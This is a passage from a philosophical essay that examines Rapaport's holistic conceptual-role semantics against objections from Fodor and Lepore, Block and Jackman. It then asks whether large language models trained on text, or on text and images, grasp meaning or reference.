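Fodor and Lepore also use Quine against the usual argument for holism, which depends on there being no principled way to count only some inferences toward meaning. The analytic-synthetic distinction provides one if it is sound, and if it isn't, they think compositionality refutes the idea that inferences make up meaning at all. This objection affects Rapaport less because he argues for holism from the claim that symbols in a closed network have only their relations to one another. But that claim doesn't show that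 every relation counts toward meaning.

### Block puts more into the words

Block keeps whole roles and includes more in the role of each word. If you believe that brown cows are dangerous, part of the role of "cow" for you is that you infer "dangerous if brown" from it, and combining that with "brown" gives you "dangerous". (Block's own example is rattling snakes.) Holists and their critics disagree about whether "dangerous if brown" is part of what "cow" means, though Fodor and Lepore could insist that it isn't. Block concludes that the compositionality argument assumes holism is false, so it can't refute holism. His reply also works for the two farmers, because the full role of "cow" includes the probability that a cow is dangerous given that it is brown, and the farmers differ about that.

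He gives an explicit construction. Where S is a sentence and w a word:

role(S) = (the inferences to S, the inferences from S)

role(w) = the set of role(S) for every sentence S that contains w

On this definition, the role of "cow" includes the role of "Brown cows are dangerous", so the roles of the words fix the role of the sentence. But this is composition in a rather empty sense, since nobody learns "cow" by first learning the roles of all the sentences about cows. Jackman objects to replies of this kind that the meaning of "brown" would then depend partly on the meaning of "brown cow", whereas compositionality traditionally means that the meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its words. Block concedes that explaining how people understand new sentences requires a further psychological theory.

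In a 1992 book, Fodor and Lepore objected that treating every inference as part of meaning makes every inference analytic, an idea they called "perfectly mad". Block answers that inner roles are neither true nor false, so they can't make anything true by meaning alone. On a planet where water is rare and most of what people call "liquid" consists of slippery grains, the sentence "Water is a liquid" could have the same inner role as it does for us and still be false. Rapaport can use this defense too, since he also thinks that truth conditions require a third-person perspective.

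### Jackman separates meaning from what determines it

Jackman thinks the compositionality argument works against the claim that meaning is role, but not against the weaker claim that role determines meaning. Similarly, votes determine who wins an election, but the winner is a person, not the votes, and many different combinations of votes would have elected the same person.

His model is the American philosopher Donald Davidson. On Davidson's view, as Jackman presents it, "cow" applies to cows and "brown" to brown things, so "brown cow" applies to whatever is both. These meanings compose without difficulty. Holism is part of the explanation of why the words apply to those things. The right interpretation of a speaker makes as many of her beliefs true as possible, and finding it means considering all her words together. Two people with different beliefs can still mean the same things by their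 words, so the view also answers the argument about shared meanings.

Jackman's account is an attractive way to keep some of holism, but Rapaport would have to change his theory to adopt it. For Jackman, a word's meaning depends on which things in the world it applies to, and those things, such as cows, are outside the network of symbols that determines meaning in Rapaport's theory.

### Which argument hurts Rapaport more?

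In his 2003 reply, Rapaport treats the problem of sharing as Fodor and Lepore's main complaint, although they thought compositionality was the more serious problem, and he doesn't answer the brown cow example. His 2002 paper cites three papers on compositionality by the philosopher of language Jeff Pelletier. In one of them, *The Principle of Semantic Compositionality*, Pelletier points out that the principle is vague about what meaning is and what counts as a part. A holist could fairly ask which version is non-negotiable. The philosopher Robert Brandom, for example, argues that simpler expressions can together fix the meanings of more complex ones even if the meaning of a phrase doesn't depend on its own parts alone. He thinks this is enough to explain how people learn a language.

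SNePS also provides some of the psychology that Block leaves out. When Cassie first hears "brown cow", she can build a new node with arrows to her existing nodes for "brown" and "cow", and infer that a brown cow is an animal. This would explain how she understands a phrase she has never heard before. If someone later tells her that brown cows are dangerous, she can attach that belief to the new node. But the explanation depends on how she built the node, not on what she later connects to it, so Rapaport would have to say why the phrase's meaning is its whole role and not just the original structure.

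Even so, the argument about sharing is a bigger problem for his version of holism. All holists who identify meaning with role have to answer the brown cow argument, and Block's reply is as useful to Rapaport as to anyone else. The best reply about sharing relies on what words apply to in the world, which Rapaport leaves out of his explanation of understanding. He can explain why Cassie and Oscar keep talking and why each thinks the other has understood. But if they are both wrong and the conversation never breaks down, he can't explain their mistake without referring to something outside their networks.

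## Whether meaning needs a link to the world, and the case of language models

The mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn once overheard some chemists discussing a molecular structure they were struggling to understand. He thought they were talking about lattice theory, a branch of mathematics, because everything they said made sense as a statement about lattices. He told them the solution in terms of lattice theory, and they understood it as chemistry. Rapaport, who heard the story from de Bruijn, uses it to show that a conversation can succeed even if the speakers have different subjects in mind. But the story also supports an objection to his theory. If the same relations among symbols fit both lattices and molecules, those relations can't be what made the chemists' words refer to molecules.

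### Why matching structures leave the subject open

Suppose you know only that A is joined to B and B to C, but A is not joined to C. This is true of a water molecule, if A and C are the hydrogen atoms, B is the oxygen atom and "joined" means chemically bonded. It is also true of three stations on a railway line, if "joined" means that a train goes from one to the other without stopping.

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman made a general objection of this kind. Given enough objects, one can always define relations among them that have any structure one likes. Learning that some relations or other have a certain structure therefore tells us little more than how many objects there are. Most of these rival readings would be absurdly contrived, and de Bruijn's would probably have failed if the chemists had mentioned a smell. But a contrived reading still fits the structure, so something other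 than structure has to rule it out.

The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker called such readings "crazy interpretations". Rapaport can't rule them out, as his example of chess and the battle showed, but he thinks they are harmless because speakers' shared social environment limits the possible readings. If a difference between readings has practical effects, the speakers will negotiate. His colleague Stuart Shapiro pointed out that a practical difference could also come from perceiving and handling things together, as it might have if the chemists had passed de Bruijn a flask. Rapaport replies that each person's mental representation of the flask is what matters.

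This explains how people get along, but the chemists were talking about molecules whether or not anyone ever discovered de Bruijn's mistake.

### Robots and symbol grounding

One way to give symbols meaning might be to connect them to things in the world. In 1980 Searle discussed a suggestion from Yale that a computer could understand if it were inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs. He replied that its supporters were conceding that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding, because they had added causal relations with the outside world. He also thought the robot still wouldn't understand, because a man inside it in the computer's place would only be matching shapes, without knowing that some of the symbols came from the camera and others moved the limbs.

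Searle's story of the man inside the robot has the same weakness as his reply about the whole system, since the robot might understand something that the man doesn't. His other point is a bigger problem for Rapaport, who wants to show that syntax is enough and so can't simply add causal relations to it.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the difficulty the "symbol grounding problem" in 1990. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (Havlík, 2023) describes Harnad's solution. The senses produce copies of the patterns that objects project onto them, and the mind reduces these copies to the features that distinguish one category from others. A basic set of names gets its meaning from these categories, and the system can build the rest of its vocabulary by combining them. For example, a machine that could recognize horses and stripes could learn "zebra" from the phrase "striped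 horse".

Rapaport answered in 1995 that grounding a word in perception connects one internal representation, of the word, with another, of the thing. In his view, percepts are internal symbols too, so grounding leaves us inside the circle of words; "at best, it widens the circle". He and Searle agree that a camera only supplies more symbols. Searle concludes that a camera can't produce understanding, while Rapaport concludes that our eyes don't give us anything different in kind.

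Rapaport is right that seeing a cat doesn't put a cat in your head, but Harnad's argument doesn't need it to. Cats regularly cause one kind of percept and dogs another. Even if that connection is merely causal, as Rapaport holds, it would rule out reading "cat" as referring to a lattice, which the structure of the network could not do.

### The octopus and the postage stamp

A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. A model trained on text alone can learn only from relations among symbols, so it is a good test of these arguments. Harnad wrote in 1991 that it was hard to imagine a machine chatting coherently about objects "till doomsday" without ever having encountered any (quoted in Rapaport 2025, *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*). Language models have since shown that a machine can do this at least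 for a long time, but that doesn't settle whether they understand what they produce.

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable and listens to two people exchanging messages. It learns to use their words correctly, but it has never seen a coconut and couldn't pick one out from a group of objects. Knowing that "coconut" often appears near "palm" wouldn't help, because the octopus doesn't know what a palm is either. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. Their conclusion is hard to avoid if we accept that definition, so a critic has to reject it.

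Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the view that meaning requires a link to the world. "Justice" has no object to point to, and "perpetual motion machine" can't have one. Postage stamps exist, but they could be made of glass or be too small to see, and ants might use pheromones as stamps. A stamp is roughly something you pay for and attach to a letter so that it will be delivered. On this view, the meaning of "postage stamp" is mainly its role among concepts such as payment and delivery, and reference is only an optional part of that role. A model can learn about such roles from text because people who had the concepts wrote it, just as a physicist can learn about gravity from the movements of the moon.

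They accept that the octopus doesn't know what coconuts look like, which is part of the role of "coconut". They compare the octopus to people who used the word "water" before anyone knew that water was H₂O. The comparison understates what the octopus lacks, because those people could find water and drink it. The argument works much better for stamps and treaties than for coconuts.

Text contains a surprising amount of information about what things look like. Piantadosi and Hill cite a 2021 study by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues in which a model trained on text recovered important features of the geometry of color, in which, for example, orange lies between red and yellow. They also cite work by Patel and Pavlick in which a few examples connecting words with what they stand for were enough for language models to align their own structure with the real one. This is like having an accurate map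 with no names on it. Once you recognize a few landmarks, you can name everything else, but without them you might not know which country the map shows.

Havlík, who draws on Rapaport, goes further and argues that the body of text as a whole grounds the meanings in a language model. He thinks pointing at an animal and saying "this is a cat" can't give "cat" its meaning, because the word applies to countless animals that nobody is pointing at. In his view, pointing only helps people coordinate their language with the world. He is right that a single act of pointing can't fix the meaning of a general word. But a child sees many cats, and people correct her when she calls a dog a cat. Havlík doesn't show that this experience contributes nothing to the word's meaning.

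### Do a model's words need intentions behind them?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, raise a different objection, that language models' output has no meaning because the models lack the right intentions, although readers can still learn from it. If Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, her intention determines whether she has said something about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They argue that all words need intentions in this way, because any sequence of sounds or marks has endless possible interpretations.

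The intentions they have in mind don't need to be conscious. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and a thought containing one of them only has to explain why she spoke. They say a model can't have anything similar because it encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whatever the word refers to. That is true only when the word first enters the model. As Havlík explains, current models adjust a word's vector to its context, so "bat" can have a different vector in a text about cricket than in one about caves.

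If one of those internal states led the model to write "bat", that state would do much of what Sita's concept does for her. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the state itself needs an interpretation. But de Bruijn's story raises the same problem, which also applies to brain states.

Another possibility is that models borrow the meanings of their words. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen point out that someone who has read only a single false sentence about the mathematician Peano can still refer to him, because she picked up the name from a community that uses it for him. A model's training text also comes from such a community. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply, following the philosopher Saul Kripke, that she must also intend to use the name as others do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark does not use it to refer to the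 emperor.

### Where the positions part

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts these views by whether they attribute to models "inferential semantics" (relations between pieces of text) and "referential semantics" (relations between words and the world, or some representation of it). He also distinguishes views by where reference comes from. The philosopher Patrick Butlin, for instance, thinks it comes from conversation with people, so the only models that can have it are chatbots.

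| Who holds the view | Inferential semantics? | Referential semantics? | Where reference comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searle; Bender and Koller | No | No | |
| Rapaport in 2002; Piantadosi and Hill | Yes | No | |
| Søgaard in earlier work | Yes | Yes | Internal structure that matches the world |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Yes | Yes | The history of the words |
| Butlin | Yes | Chatbots only | Conversation with people |
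| Søgaard in 2025 | Yes | Yes | Both internal structure and history |

Søgaard suspects that the views in the first two rows differ mainly in what they call "syntax". He argues that models also have reference, because researchers have extracted bilingual dictionaries by matching the arrangement of words in one language with that in another, without using any translations. He thinks this would be impossible if models had learned only relations among expressions. But words in two languages could match simply because they have similar roles, as the chemists' words matched de Bruijn's. Matches between language models and image models are better evidence of reference, since objects in the world helped to produce the images.

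Søgaard answers Newman by saying that the way of measuring distances between a model's representations is fixed in advance, so nobody can invent relations to produce a match. A match between two sets of representations can therefore be a real discovery, but it doesn't show what either set is about. Søgaard allows for this by claiming evidence only for "weak" reference, which relates words to a representation of the world rather than to the world itself.

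Weak reference is close to what Rapaport thinks people have. But in his theory, the word and the percept belong to the same thinker, who can use the connection between them. When researchers match a text-only model with a separate image model, the researchers have access to the connection but the text-only model does not.

Søgaard rejects Butlin's view because training a model to be a chatbot might leave it unchanged. There would then be two identical models, only one of which could refer to anything. He finds this absurd, but anyone who accepts Putnam's Twin Earth example already thinks that speakers who are the same inside can mean different things.

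### Rapaport's view in 2025

Rapaport published an assessment of language models in January 2025. He keeps his wide definition of "syntax" and reserves "semantics" for relations between the system and the outside world. By these definitions, he says, conceptual-role semantics is really syntactic, and language models operate syntactically too. They predict which words are likely rather than which sentences are true; for example, "pigs fly" may be a more common phrase than "pigs walk". He thinks models plausibly process natural language, but finds it "not at all clear" that they understand it.

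This is mostly a change of vocabulary, though it sounds like a concession to Searle. Rapaport had long held that conceptual roles were syntactic in Morris's sense, but he had also counted them as semantics, which he no longer does. In the same paper he still argues, against Searle's third axiom, that syntax can provide what understanding requires. Under the new definitions, a human brain also operates syntactically, since it only fires neurons.

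His real reservation is that the language models of the time had symbols for words at most, and none for the things or concepts that the words name. He says that conceptual roles are not enough for understanding unless some of the symbols are internal representatives, or "avatars", of outside objects. He had already relied on such representatives in the 1990s, so the paper doesn't revise his theory. But a symbol for coconuts raises the same problem as the node for redness. If it represents coconuts through its role alone, a model trained on text might have such a symbol too.

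Rapaport has two replies to the octopus argument. The first is that people often work out the meaning of an unfamiliar word from the surrounding text. This is weak, because such readers already understand most of the other words and the octopus understands none. His better reply is that the octopus might understand if it could see what the two people were talking about. He notes that Bender and Koller similarly allow that a system might learn meaning if its training included the right kind of data about the world. They would count such data as an addition to form, whereas Rapaport thinks that data inside the system is just more syntax.

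He also lists 14 things a machine would need to convince an expert judge that it is intelligent. They include making plans, revising beliefs, remembering what it has learned, caring about truth and having a model of the world. His examples of failure come from models of 2023 and 2024, one of which gave "struther" as an anagram of "threads". Newer models can make and carry out long plans, so they now meet some of the requirements on the list.

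Some of his other requirements concern how a system works inside. For example, he objects that models draw inferences without a reasoning module and seem to revise their beliefs without a module for that. This objection fits poorly with his view, elsewhere in the paper, that intelligence could come from what Alan Turing called "donkey work". If a network revised its beliefs reliably, it is unclear why it would need a separate module to do so.

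### Learning from text and from images

On Rapaport's theory, a model trained only on text would understand some words better than others. It might understand "treaty" quite well, because most of the word's role consists of connections to other words. Its understanding of "coconut" would lack much more, including how a coconut looks and tastes.

A text-only model might still have symbols for concepts as well as words. In Rapaport's example, "lawyer" and "attorney" are both connected to a third symbol, which is their meaning. A text-only model could have an internal state that both words activate and that it uses when reasoning about either. That state would play the same role as the third symbol. Piantadosi and Hill argue that one can't tell whether a model has such states from its training data alone, so Rapaport's claim that models lack them needs evidence from inside the models.

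A model that also learns from images can connect the word "coconut" with patterns of pixels. Rapaport thinks such a model could have the representatives he asks for, and that the difference between language models and people on this point is practical rather than one of principle. The model encodes words and pictures in the same way, but he doesn't see this as a problem because he thinks brains do too. An octopus with this training could pick out the coconut, and anyone who took its words to be about lattices would have to explain why it connected them with pictures of fruit. Many current models take in images, so Rapaport's main reservation doesn't apply to them in the same way.

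But suppose two models learn from the same text and from pictures that look identical, though one set shows real coconuts and the other shows perfect plastic copies. The models end up exactly alike, and on Rapaport's theory they understand "coconut" equally well. Nothing inside the second model could determine whether its word applies to the fruit, which the people who wrote the text were talking about, or to the plastic copies in its pictures.
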